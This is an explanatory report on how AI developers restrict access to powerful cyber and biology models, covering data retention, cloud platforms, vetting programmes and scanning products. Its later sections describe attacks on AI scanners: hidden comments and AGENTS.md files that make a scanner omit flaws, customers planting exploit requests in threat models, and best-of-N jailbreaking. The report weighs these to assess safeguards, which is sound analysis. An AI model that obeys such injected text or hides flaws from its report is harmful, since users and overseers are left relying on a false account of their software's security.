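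Opus models can also do this work. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reported that Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets in an earlier experiment using both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In November, Anthropic published scores from a 24-hour binder design test. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, higher than Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. In binder design, a scientist is therefore limited more by the safeguards than by which of these models they can use.

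None of these tests measured whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic assessed that risk with expert red teams, automated tests and an exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5, but still below its threshold for replacing scarce specialists in creating new weapons. R&D World reports that the model had reached the lower threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training.

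### Biological design tools

Claude designed the binders by running specialist programs that other people had published. Restricting access to Claude does not restrict access to those programs, and an expert can use them without Claude. Claude adds the skill to choose the right programs, run them and recover from failures.

Computing costs also limit who can do this work. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says that Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on computing in the earlier binder experiment, more than most protein designers could afford. The company then used an internal model to speed up more than 30 open-source biology models about fourfold on average, and released the improved code publicly. If costs fell in line with running time, the same work would cost up to about $2,500 per target.

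Anthropic therefore restricts access to models that are skilled at operating these tools, while making the tools faster and cheaper. Faster tools plainly help drug researchers, and the two policies are compatible as long as that skill remains scarce. They will be harder to reconcile if anyone can download a general model that runs the tools as well as Mythos does.

An international group of more than 100 scientists called for tighter controls at an earlier stage, on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems, Axios reported. This could limit the abilities of open-source tools as well as commercial ones, because developers cannot train a model on data they do not have. It would do little about data that people have already copied, and someone would still have to decide which researchers could have the rest.

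Developers who run a design or analysis tool on their own computers can also vet its users. Google did this with its DNA model AlphaGenome until November. Vetting is of little use for tools that people can already download, including those Claude used to design its binders.

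## What changes when a model is sold through clouds and other companies?

A developer that sells a model directly can log customers' requests, check the logs for misuse and close accounts. When it sells through a cloud platform, different companies may hold those powers.

An insurer might build an assistant for its claims staff on Claude Fable 5.2 and buy access to the model through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that sells access to models from many developers. Anthropic trained the model, AWS runs it, and the insurer's employees use the assistant. Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry offer the same kind of service as Bedrock. The table shows what each party could do in early December 2026 if the insurer had no special exemption.

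| | Holds | Can see | Can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | No prompts or answers | No content, because AWS does not share it | The insurer's place in restricted programmes |
| AWS, the cloud platform | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Patterns across the insurer's requests; staff may review the content | The insurer's access to the model, or to Bedrock as a whole |
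| The insurer | Whatever its own software records | Which employee asked what, if it keeps records | Any employee, or the model for the whole company |
| The employee | Their own conversations | Their own use | Nothing |

Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the insurer is responsible for what its users send. If AWS detects a possible violation, it emails the address on the insurer's account to ask for information. It can suspend access if the insurer has broken the rules or doesn't reply, so the insurer could lose access because nobody reads that mailbox. AWS would struggle to identify a dishonest employee, since it sees requests from the insurer's account and usually only the insurer can match a request to a person.

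### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Regulated businesses used to avoid most of this record-keeping through zero data retention, where the provider ran automated checks on each request as it arrived and then discarded it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers' data on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS for every earlier Claude model.

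On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days on every platform. Customers with zero retention agreements could keep those agreements for older models. Little changed for people with personal subscriptions, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

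Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that keeps the requests can detect the pattern after the first few dozen and block the account, which isn't possible if each request is discarded after it is checked. Anthropic also cited espionage and extortion campaigns, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added the theft of business customers' login details. A thief's individual requests can look ordinary, so the developer has to compare them with the real customer's normal behavior.

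By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log that they cannot alter records their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires otherwise.

These limits didn't solve the problem for many banks, law firms and drug companies. Their own rules often restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, no matter how careful an outsider is. A business that lets another company store its data may also have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts.

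The change was especially awkward on Bedrock. When Fable 5 launched, AWS told customers that once they opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Security analysts at Securosis objected that without that boundary, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". The complaint is fair for customers who chose Bedrock to keep data inside AWS, though others use it mainly because they already have an AWS contract.

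AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, AWS itself stores the data for up to 30 days, its own staff do any review, and nothing goes to Anthropic. AWS describes this as its practice "today", so it is unclear whether any customer's data reached Anthropic over the summer.

Customers still have to agree to the storage before they can use Fable. An administrator can forbid the storage across a whole company, but then Fable won't run there. The agreement doesn't extend to other models, so a team that uses both Fable and Claude Opus 4.8 in one project has only its Fable traffic stored.

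AWS stores less traffic from OpenAI's commercial models on Bedrock, keeping only what a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days. This is better for privacy but would be little help against an attack made up of requests that each look harmless, because AWS would have no record of them to compare.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing

OpenAI was the first to announce a way to look for patterns without holding customers' data, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called it an "immediate competitive wedge" against Anthropic. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers.

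The basic idea is the same. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, and the developer's software analyses them there or retrieves them for automated checks. Anthropic's system lets the customer hold the encryption keys and decide who has access. Its software examines a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

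The systems differ in what happens after a flag. OpenAI's customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can choose to show it the conversation. Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic says its own employees don't need to review anything, but doesn't say whether it learns that a flag was raised.

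Sending flags to the customer should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen login, because the bank wants the thief caught. It works less well if the wrongdoer is the customer or the person who reads the alerts. OpenAI's version handles that case better, if a category and a severity are enough to act on. Anthropic partly compensates by deciding which customers are eligible. Those customers also have to staff the queue of alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

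*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone sending private data to an AI service should ask where the company stores it, for how long, and how the company uses it. The new systems are much better on storage, but they change less about use, because the developer's software still has to read the content to find patterns in it, even if no employee can.

OpenAI's commitment to zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI can withdraw it from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then store their content in encrypted form on its own systems, without human review unless the law requires it. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged content and have staff read it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore require retention, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention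 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented them as opposites in August. Anthropic required it for a whole class of models from the start, while OpenAI's terms let it impose retention on individual customers.

Both systems were in use by early December, though neither was open to everyone. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the form does not guarantee access. OpenAI's documentation lists Private Safety Processing as a current option for approved customers who set up their own storage. Organisations need it to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API with zero retention.

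According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work until they move to the new system. Some products built on Claude can offer the same option to their business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. On Bedrock, the option ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all of these customers' Fable traffic too. AWS plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys. A bank that can't accept storage by AWS will have to stop using Fable on Bedrock unless AWS makes customer-owned storage available within weeks.

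### Restricted cyber models on Bedrock

The choice of cloud also affects who can join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The table combines Anthropic's retention rules with its rules for the programme.

| How the customer buys Claude | Who stores Fable traffic by default | Access to the cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | All tiers, depending on the plan |
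| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | All tiers |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Only with an exemption from data retention |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google Cloud | All tiers, after turning on data sharing with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's guidance does not specify | All tiers |

AWS sells Claude through two services that are easy to confuse. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service, sold through an AWS account, so Anthropic stores the data. AWS stores the data when customers use Bedrock. A security team that can't join the programme through Bedrock may still be able to use its AWS account to join through Claude Platform, if its employer lets Anthropic store its data.

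Anthropic says the limit on Bedrock exists because the platform doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. This is hard to reconcile with AWS's statement that its staff may review flagged Fable traffic. Anthropic may want its own reviewers, who would know what each member is permitted to do. An exploit that looks criminal to an AWS employee could be one that a Red Team member had told Anthropic it would write. But neither company has explained the difference.

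Oddly, Bedrock customers can join the programme if they are exempt from data retention, but not if they agree to let AWS store and read everything. Anthropic has at least judged the exempt customers eligible for less monitoring, but it will know less about how they use more dangerous skills. It plans to admit Bedrock customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but its guidance for the programme still described that system as unavailable on Bedrock after the release of Mythos 5.2 in November.

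OpenAI put its restricted models on Bedrock much sooner. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both levels of access on 11 August, the day after the company released GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI must approve the customer first. The customer then asks its AWS account team for access, according to AWS.

OpenAI seems willing to rely more on automated monitoring than Anthropic, since AWS mentions no human review for OpenAI's models. But the models OpenAI offers through Bedrock are also older than those it offers directly. It lists only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Daybreak customers on Bedrock, and directs organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber to Codex or its own API. A defender who works only in Bedrock therefore can't get OpenAI's strongest security model, and needs an exemption to get Anthropic's.

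### Why members may not resell access

OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for customers or other outsiders. Proxying means passing someone else's requests through your own account, and embedding means building the model into a product. OpenAI's wording is more specific than Google DeepMind's ban on sharing, redistributing or selling Fairwind access. It covers a customer app built on the model, even if customers never deal with the model directly, whereas a Fairwind member would have to ask Google whether such an app counts as sharing access.

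Anthropic allows more but requires approval. Other companies' platforms that run on Claude can offer the Defense and Red Team tiers, but each of their customers must still apply to Anthropic for verification. A member that wants to use Claude in client work must register each service or product separately. Anthropic does not yet accept products whose users can prompt the model freely. A member that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

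Resale would undo the developer's vetting, because the developer would have checked the seller but not the buyers writing the prompts. Resale would also make monitoring harder, because requests from many unrelated buyers would arrive through one account and show no pattern of normal use. If one buyer used the model to attack a hospital, the developer might have to cut off all the other buyers on that account.

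For the same reason, buying a restricted model doesn't guarantee access to it. A contract sets the price and who is liable for what, but paying isn't evidence of good intentions. A cloud contract guarantees even less, because AWS can't promise an approval that only OpenAI can give. Anthropic requires approval before a customer can buy Mythos through a cloud platform. A customer with a committed contract then fills in a short form and accepts an offer in the cloud provider's marketplace, and access starts about five business days after approval. A company negotiating a large cloud deal mainly to get a restricted model would be wise to get the developer's approval before signing.

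Unofficial resellers break these rules by selling strangers access to accounts they have opened or bought, so the developer sees a paying customer instead of the people writing the prompts. The fake accounts used for distillation hide their users in much the same way. Buyers also take a risk, because the reseller can read everything they send and receive and may not supply the model it advertises.

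A reseller would need an approved member's account to sell access to a restricted model. Physical security keys and short-lived credentials make these accounts harder to share, but they can't stop a member from passing on other people's requests by hand.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, April 2026

In the best-documented failure of restricted access, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get the model. No reseller was involved, nor, as far as the reports show, was a customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that the group had been using the model, citing an unnamed source and documents. The Next Web reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration,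 which makes the central claim hard to doubt.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The failure was therefore at one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and neither checks on Glasswing members nor a ban on resale would have prevented it. Despite the word "leaked", the reports describe people using the model on someone else's computers, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

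David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. More users mean more chances for a mistake, but this group reportedly got in another way. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The incident makes that more plausible but isn't evidence of it, because the group started with a contractor's inside access and an outside attacker would need another way in.

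When Bloomberg published its report, the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks and still had access. The group reportedly avoided cyberattacks, so a classifier for dangerous requests might have flagged nothing. To catch the group, Anthropic would have needed to notice that the wrong people were using the account. It later said it needed stored traffic to detect this, among other things. But storing traffic helps only if the monitoring also covers contractors' systems, and Anthropic's June retention rules were written for customers.

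## How can people benefit from a model they cannot use?

People can benefit from a restricted model without using it themselves. A hospital can hire a security firm that has access to the model, or buy a scanner that runs the model in the background. Anyone who updates Chrome gets the fix for a flaw that OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber found. The table lists five such routes, starting with the one that reaches the fewest people.

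| Route | Who directs the model | What other people receive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Staff of an approved firm | Finished work, such as a report or repaired code | A penetration test by an OpenAI partner |
| Constrained product | The product's own software | Set outputs, such as a description of a flaw and a suggested fix | Claude Security, which scans code with Claude Mythos |
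| Same tool, public model | The tool, or the customer directly | The tool's usual output, from a model on general sale | CodeMender with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Published results | The developer or a partner | A patch or proof that anyone can use | The Chrome repair |
| Later release | The customer, after a wait | The capability itself, usually with safeguards | Gemini 4 Carbon |

### Managed services and products for customers

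Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program need separate approval to use Claude for their own customers. Anthropic sorts these uses into three classes by how much control the customer gets over the model.

| Class | How the customer gets Claude's work | Anthropic's position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's staff operate the model and review the finished work before handing it over | Accepts applications |
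| Constrained product | The customer uses a tool, but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Accepts applications for Defense Access only, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | The customer can prompt the model or see its answers as written | Does not accept applications yet |

In October, Anthropic accepted only managed services, and its rules counted a scanner as a product even if customers could only start it or change its settings. Anthropic now aims to review a managed service or constrained product in about a week. The applicant has to describe what customers receive and name a company officer who signs off on the application.

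It makes sense that Anthropic opened managed services first. A tester working on a client's network can notice an odd request and ask who owns the system. But testers' time is expensive, so this route can serve only a limited number of hospitals. A constrained product can serve thousands of customers with no extra staff, but any of them could take advantage of a mistake in its design. That may be why Anthropic limits these products to Defense Access, which doesn't cover developing exploits. A firm that wants to sell penetration testing with Claude has to do it as a managed service.

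OpenAI's partner programme started in June 2026, when ITPro reported that partners could build GPT-5.5, with safeguards loosened for vetted defenders, into their products and services. Under the programme, only the partner has access to the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) extended the programme in August to both levels of Daybreak, its scheme for approved defenders. The partners include consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, testing firms such as NCC Group, and security software makers such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

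OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways to take part, which closely match the classes Anthropic accepts. A partner can build the model into a product that returns "curated outputs", or have its trained staff run the model and give customers the results. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and its analysts review the proposed fixes. At SentinelOne, the models help experts analyse malware and evidence of break-ins.

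OpenAI appears willing to put riskier capabilities into products than Anthropic is. Cisco is testing both Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red in scanners that look for threats hidden in AI agents' add-ons. Anthropic would not currently approve a product that used its equivalent of Red. OpenAI's written conditions are also looser. It says that, depending on the work, safeguards "can include" identity checks, agreed limits on testing, logging, monitoring and human oversight, so customers can't assume that all partners use the same ones. Anthropic asks every managed service to confirm the same six security commitments.

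OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic about who its partners are and what they do with the models, so a hospital that already uses a partner's product can find out whether it might benefit without applying to anyone. In August, Anthropic said only that it was at an early stage of building Mythos 5 into its partners' tools.

Products also give a developer more control over its own approved customers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, reported in September that OpenAI was preparing a product to help customers patch flaws and automate their work with GPT-6 Cyber. The product would also let OpenAI see more of how customers used the model.

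### What happens in a Claude Security scan

Claude Security is a constrained product that Anthropic runs itself. It looks for flaws in a company's code and suggests repairs. After hundreds of organisations had tested it, Anthropic opened it to all customers on Enterprise plans (*Claude Security is now in public beta*). The scans first ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. On 21 August Anthropic moved them to Claude Mythos 5, so a company could have its code scanned by a model it wasn't allowed to prompt.

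In the August version, an employee chose a repository, which stores a program's code and its past versions. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security* recommends picking a single directory if the repository is large. Mythos then read the code for several minutes or hours. For each flaw, it returned a category from the standard Common Weakness Enumeration list, a severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix.

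Anthropic retired that version on 23 November. In the current one, described in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a customer groups up to eight repositories into a project. Claude first writes a threat model, an account of who might attack the software and how, which the customer can correct or add documents to. Mythos scans all the code once, then checks it again as programmers make changes. It double-checks each suspected flaw before reporting it. Other Claude models handle simple steps, such as listing the files in a directory.

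Suppose the scan finds that a company's website inserts whatever people type in a search box directly into a database command. An attacker could type their own command, a technique called SQL injection. If the attacker would need a login but could then read and change customer records, Claude would normally rate the flaw High. If the same attack exposed only a few harmless fields, the rating would be Medium. The scan report gives the faulty lines of code, how an attacker would reach them, Claude's reasons for treating the flaw as real and how to fix it.

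The employee then clicks "Fix". This opens Claude Code, where one of the company's usual models writes the patch. A person has to approve the patch before it goes into the program. The project's chat window also runs on the company's usual models, so the employee never talks to Mythos, which does the searching.

Customers still need some expertise to use the results. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a check of 27 Mythos findings. Mythos had given 14 of them the wrong severity, and 13 of those ratings were too high. A team that followed the list in order would have worked on the wrong problems for its first days. A good reason to let customers correct the threat model is that severity depends partly on facts that are hard to find in the code, such as whether a program is reachable from the internet.

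Repeated scans can also disagree. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model gave different results for identical inputs during more than 500 hours of testing. Tenable concluded that companies should combine the model with conventional scanners and check what it finds. Tenable sells security software and so benefits from this conclusion, but Anthropic also tells customers to expect different results from the same code, because the agent adapts its analysis each time. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence of secure code than it looks. A penetration tester with Red Team Access could question Mythos about a doubtful finding, whereas a Claude Security customer has to ask a different model or run the scan again.

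### The same tool with a public model

Claude Security does not support zero data retention, and it is disabled if a company uses its own encryption keys. A bank that requires either can install a plugin instead. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* explains that the plugin runs a team of Claude agents in the customer's Claude Code session to map the program, build a threat model, search for flaws and review each finding independently. The method resembles Claude Security's, but the plugin uses whatever models the customer already has. OpenAI's free Life Sciences plugin similarly gives biologists the research tools without the restricted model.

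Google has published the most useful figures on how much a customer loses by running its security agent, CodeMender, on a public model. A large program contains far too many possible sequences of steps for a model to examine in one pass, and each pass by a big model is expensive, so CodeMender calls a small, cheap model several times instead. Popa and Flynn explain that its agents examine different routes through the code, check the suspected flaws and combine their work into one report. On CyberGym, a test based on hundreds of real vulnerabilities, CodeMender made up to five calls for each final report.

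Running a weaker model several times can make up for much of its weakness. If a model has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw on one pass, and the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In practice, passes are rarely this independent. Google found that basic models can keep reporting the same flaw, so a good model for repeated passes has to keep finding different ones.

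Google tested the models on Chrome's V8, giving each the same number of calls. The restricted specialist model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, found 55 distinct, confirmed issues. The public Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, about 85% as many, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36.

The models also found different issues. The specialist found 55, including 10 that both other models missed. The public Flash model found 47, of which the specialist found at most 45, so the specialist missed at least two. A company with a large budget might do well to run both the specialist and Flash. One with access only to the public model could run it more often, although that might not uncover the 10 issues that only the specialist found.

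Google ran this test itself and ran its evaluations beyond CyberGym without safety guardrails, so a customer whose requests pass through the normal safeguards might find fewer than 47 issues. Google also reports that Flash Cyber did significantly better than the public model at checking new changes to Chrome's code, where the flaws were not yet public, so no model could have seen them in training. On V8, at least, an organisation outside the restricted tier still got most of the benefit.

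Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, told Constellation Research that "the agent is better than the model by itself". If he is right, much of the value comes from software that Google already offers to any cloud customer. The V8 results don't show whether he is, because they compare models with each other, not an agent with a model by itself.

### Are fixed outputs much safer than direct access?

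Anthropic argues that the greatest danger comes from letting a user talk to the model, because a malicious user can steer it. A user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk, though Anthropic gives no figure for how much less.

The argument is strongest for writing exploits, where Mythos improves most on public models. An attacker rarely gets an exploit to work on the first attempt. They run it, see how it fails and ask the model for a change. Claude Security doesn't let users talk to Mythos in this way and has no button for producing an exploit. A scan also costs money and can take hours, which makes trial and error slow.

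Discovery is different because the product is meant to find flaws. Anthropic's terms let customers scan only code that they own and have the rights to scan. They may scan open-source code only if it is part of their own software. For code on the hosting service GitHub, an owner has to install Anthropic's app and choose which repositories it can read. For other hosts, the customer enters a web address and an access token, a kind of password that gives read access to the repository.

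These steps show that someone can read the code, but not that they own it. A thief could put a company's stolen source code in a new repository and scan that. The exception for open-source components is hard to avoid, because companies need to know about flaws in the parts they use, but it means that a customer can legitimately receive details of an unknown flaw in software that thousands of others run. The main protections are therefore the contract, the cost of an Enterprise plan and Anthropic's right to keep data when it investigates misuse. Anthropic's guide does not describe a test of whether it would notice stolen code. In a managed service, the firm's staff can ask for proof of ownership, and Anthropic requires that the customer own or operate the code.

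A report can also help an attacker who has no access to the scanner. Each finding has a section called "How the attack works", which explains how someone would reach and exploit the flaw. A repair team needs this to judge whether the problem is real, but an attacker who obtained the report could skip the search and start on the exploit, perhaps with a weaker model's help. Removing the section would not solve the problem, because a patch also shows where the flaw was. TrendAI, one of OpenAI's partners, uses cyber models to study newly published patches and protect customers who haven't installed them yet, but attackers can study the same patches.

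Reports tend to spread inside a company. Claude Security has separate roles for viewing findings, updating them and managing a project, but some members can view every project, including findings about code they have no permission to open on GitHub. Customers can also send new findings automatically to Slack or Jira. Google was more cautious with CodeMender. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* says that Google keeps session data, including pieces of code, for up to seven days and does not store the findings. A thief could therefore take less from Google, but customers have to track repairs themselves, and a thief could still steal the findings from the customers.

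Anthropic's claim is hardest to assess when hostile text is hidden in the code. Programs contain comments, documents and settings, and a model reads these along with the instructions it is supposed to follow. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that the model will mistake for an instruction. A criminal who contributes to an open-source project might add a dangerous function with a comment claiming that the company's security team has approved it. If the scanner treats the comment as true, it leaves the function out of its report.

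Some scanners are designed to take instructions from the code they scan. OpenAI tells users of its scanner, Codex Security, that a repository file called AGENTS.md can list areas to ignore. This is convenient for an honest team, but anyone who can change the file can hide part of the program from the scan. Claude Security has a less direct form of this weakness, because Claude writes the threat model from the code and then uses it to decide what to report. Misleading text in the code could affect later scans as well as the first.

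The customer could also be the attacker. Customers can't prompt Mythos, but it reads the code they write, the threat model they can edit and the documents they upload. A customer could hide a request for a working exploit in any of these and look for the answer in the section on how the attack works. The interface doesn't let customers direct the model, but they could still do so through these inputs unless Mythos reliably ignores such requests.

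Anthropic's *Claude Security* says that the tool can reach only the repositories that the customer has given it, checks each finding in several stages and changes nothing without approval. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its task. Human approval should catch a bad patch if the reviewer reads it carefully, but it can't catch a flaw that the scanner has left out, because there is no patch to review. The product page gives no results from attacks with hidden text. The outside red teams that tested Fable don't provide such results either, since they attacked a model they could prompt.

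Anthropic is probably right that a scanner carries less risk than a Mythos account with the cyber safeguards off. But it mostly reduces the risk that customers will build exploits and carry out attacks. A customer who wants to find a flaw in someone else's code gets nearly as much help from the scanner as from the model. The claim would be much more convincing if Anthropic published how often testers had extracted an exploit through a scan or hidden a flaw from the scanner.

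### Published patches and proofs

Publishing a result can help people who have never heard of the model. In August, OpenAI described how GPT-5.6-Cyber had found a serious flaw in V8, now catalogued as CVE-2026-15903. V8 translates web code into a form that computers can run quickly, and it saves time by skipping checks that seem unnecessary. In this case, it wrongly skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number.

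Programs often use a number to pick an item from a list in the computer's memory. V8 could assume that the huge number fell within the list and skip checking that as well. An attacker could then read or overwrite data beyond the end of the list, and perhaps run their own code. V8 keeps its data in a closed-off area to contain such attacks, but GPT-5.6-Cyber found another flaw that let an attacker escape it. Chrome has a further barrier around the whole process.

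OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the problem. The Next Web called this a "verified public good with a paper trail" and considered that rarer in the field than the marketing suggests. Chrome users only have to update their browser to benefit, without needing approval or an OpenAI account. People who update late benefit less and may be in more danger for a while, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

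Most of the model's findings were not yet public, including at least five flaws in a mobile operating system and the more than 400 in another system's core. OpenAI did not name the products because it was still working with their makers on repairs. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is right, but it means outsiders cannot check the count, and users don't benefit until someone writes and ships each patch.

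Human attention limits this route more than the model does. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone depends on, and 400 reports could overwhelm them. By June, more than 30 projects, including the programming language Python, had joined Patch the Planet, a scheme run by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits. According to TestingCatalog, Trail of Bits' engineers confirm the issues, remove duplicates, correct the severity ratings and write patches before the work reaches maintainers. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source projects with repairs. The fund pays in Claude credits, which cover more scans and draft patches but not paying maintainers to read them. Anthropic had earlier given $4 million in direct donations.

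A mathematical proof is easier to share than a software vulnerability, because nobody has to wait for a patch before publishing it. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematicians can build on these theorems without using the model.

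Readers can also check the work. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. People can check the other 400 or so by reading them or by translating the proofs into such code themselves. A day after releasing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

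When a company publishes a model's results but doesn't release the model, the company still chooses the questions. A mathematician whose problem was not among the 4,000 got no answer, and one who was puzzled by a step could not ask the model to explain it. Similarly, OpenAI chose to study V8, while the maker of little-known hospital software has to hope that somebody with access to the model will choose to examine it.

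### Waiting for a later release

A later release lets people use the model themselves and choose what to ask it. The wait can be short. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 29 October that Google was limiting Carbon to vetted defenders for the time being. Google released it on its cloud platform 12 days later. On 1 October, Google had announced the same order for Gemini 4 Argon. Defenders would get it first, without its cyber guardrails, and developers, businesses and consumers would get the model later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

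The public often gets only part of what the first users had. Fable 5, for example, came nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, without most of the cyber skills. Fable 5.1, which could search source code for flaws, arrived 11 days after the Claude Security scanner had moved to Mythos. Companies that had bought the scanner for that skill could now get much of it from a public model, with fewer limits on how they asked. The scanner still offers repeated scans, checked findings and a record of repairs, but these are features of the product and would be useful with either model.

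Developers give two reasons for making the public wait. One is to give defenders a head start, in which case the restriction should end once they have had time to patch. The other is to prevent misuse. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. That concern has no natural end date, because new software brings new flaws and the model will still be good at writing exploits. For such skills, most people may have to rely on services, products and patches for as long as the model remains useful.

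## Does restricting access protect anyone?

Restricting a model has helped most where a software maker had enough staff to fix the flaws the model found. Using Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had a harder time. By late summer 2026, when people could download a model that Anthropic considers comparable, about nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic had confirmed in open-source software still had no known patch.

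Anthropic claims that restricting Mythos gave defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models went on general release or reached malicious actors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this window "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The window's value depends on how long it lasts and how many flaws defenders fix in that time.

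### A hypothetical head start

Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers get an equally good model five months later. If programmers fix 50 flaws a month, they will have fixed 250 by then, leaving 750 open. A ten-month lead would double the number fixed to 500, as would fixing 100 a month for five months. If programmers fix only 10 a month, even a ten-month lead leaves 900 flaws open.

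This arithmetic overstates the benefit of restricting access in some ways. A fix protects only the people who install it, so all 1,000 flaws still work against anyone running the old version. An attacker also needs only one flaw, so fixing three of a program's four exploitable flaws may not help much if the fourth is as easy to find. On the other hand, attackers might never look for most of the 750, or might find them useless.

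### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing launched, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, although it pointed to faster patching at Palo Alto Networks and Oracle.

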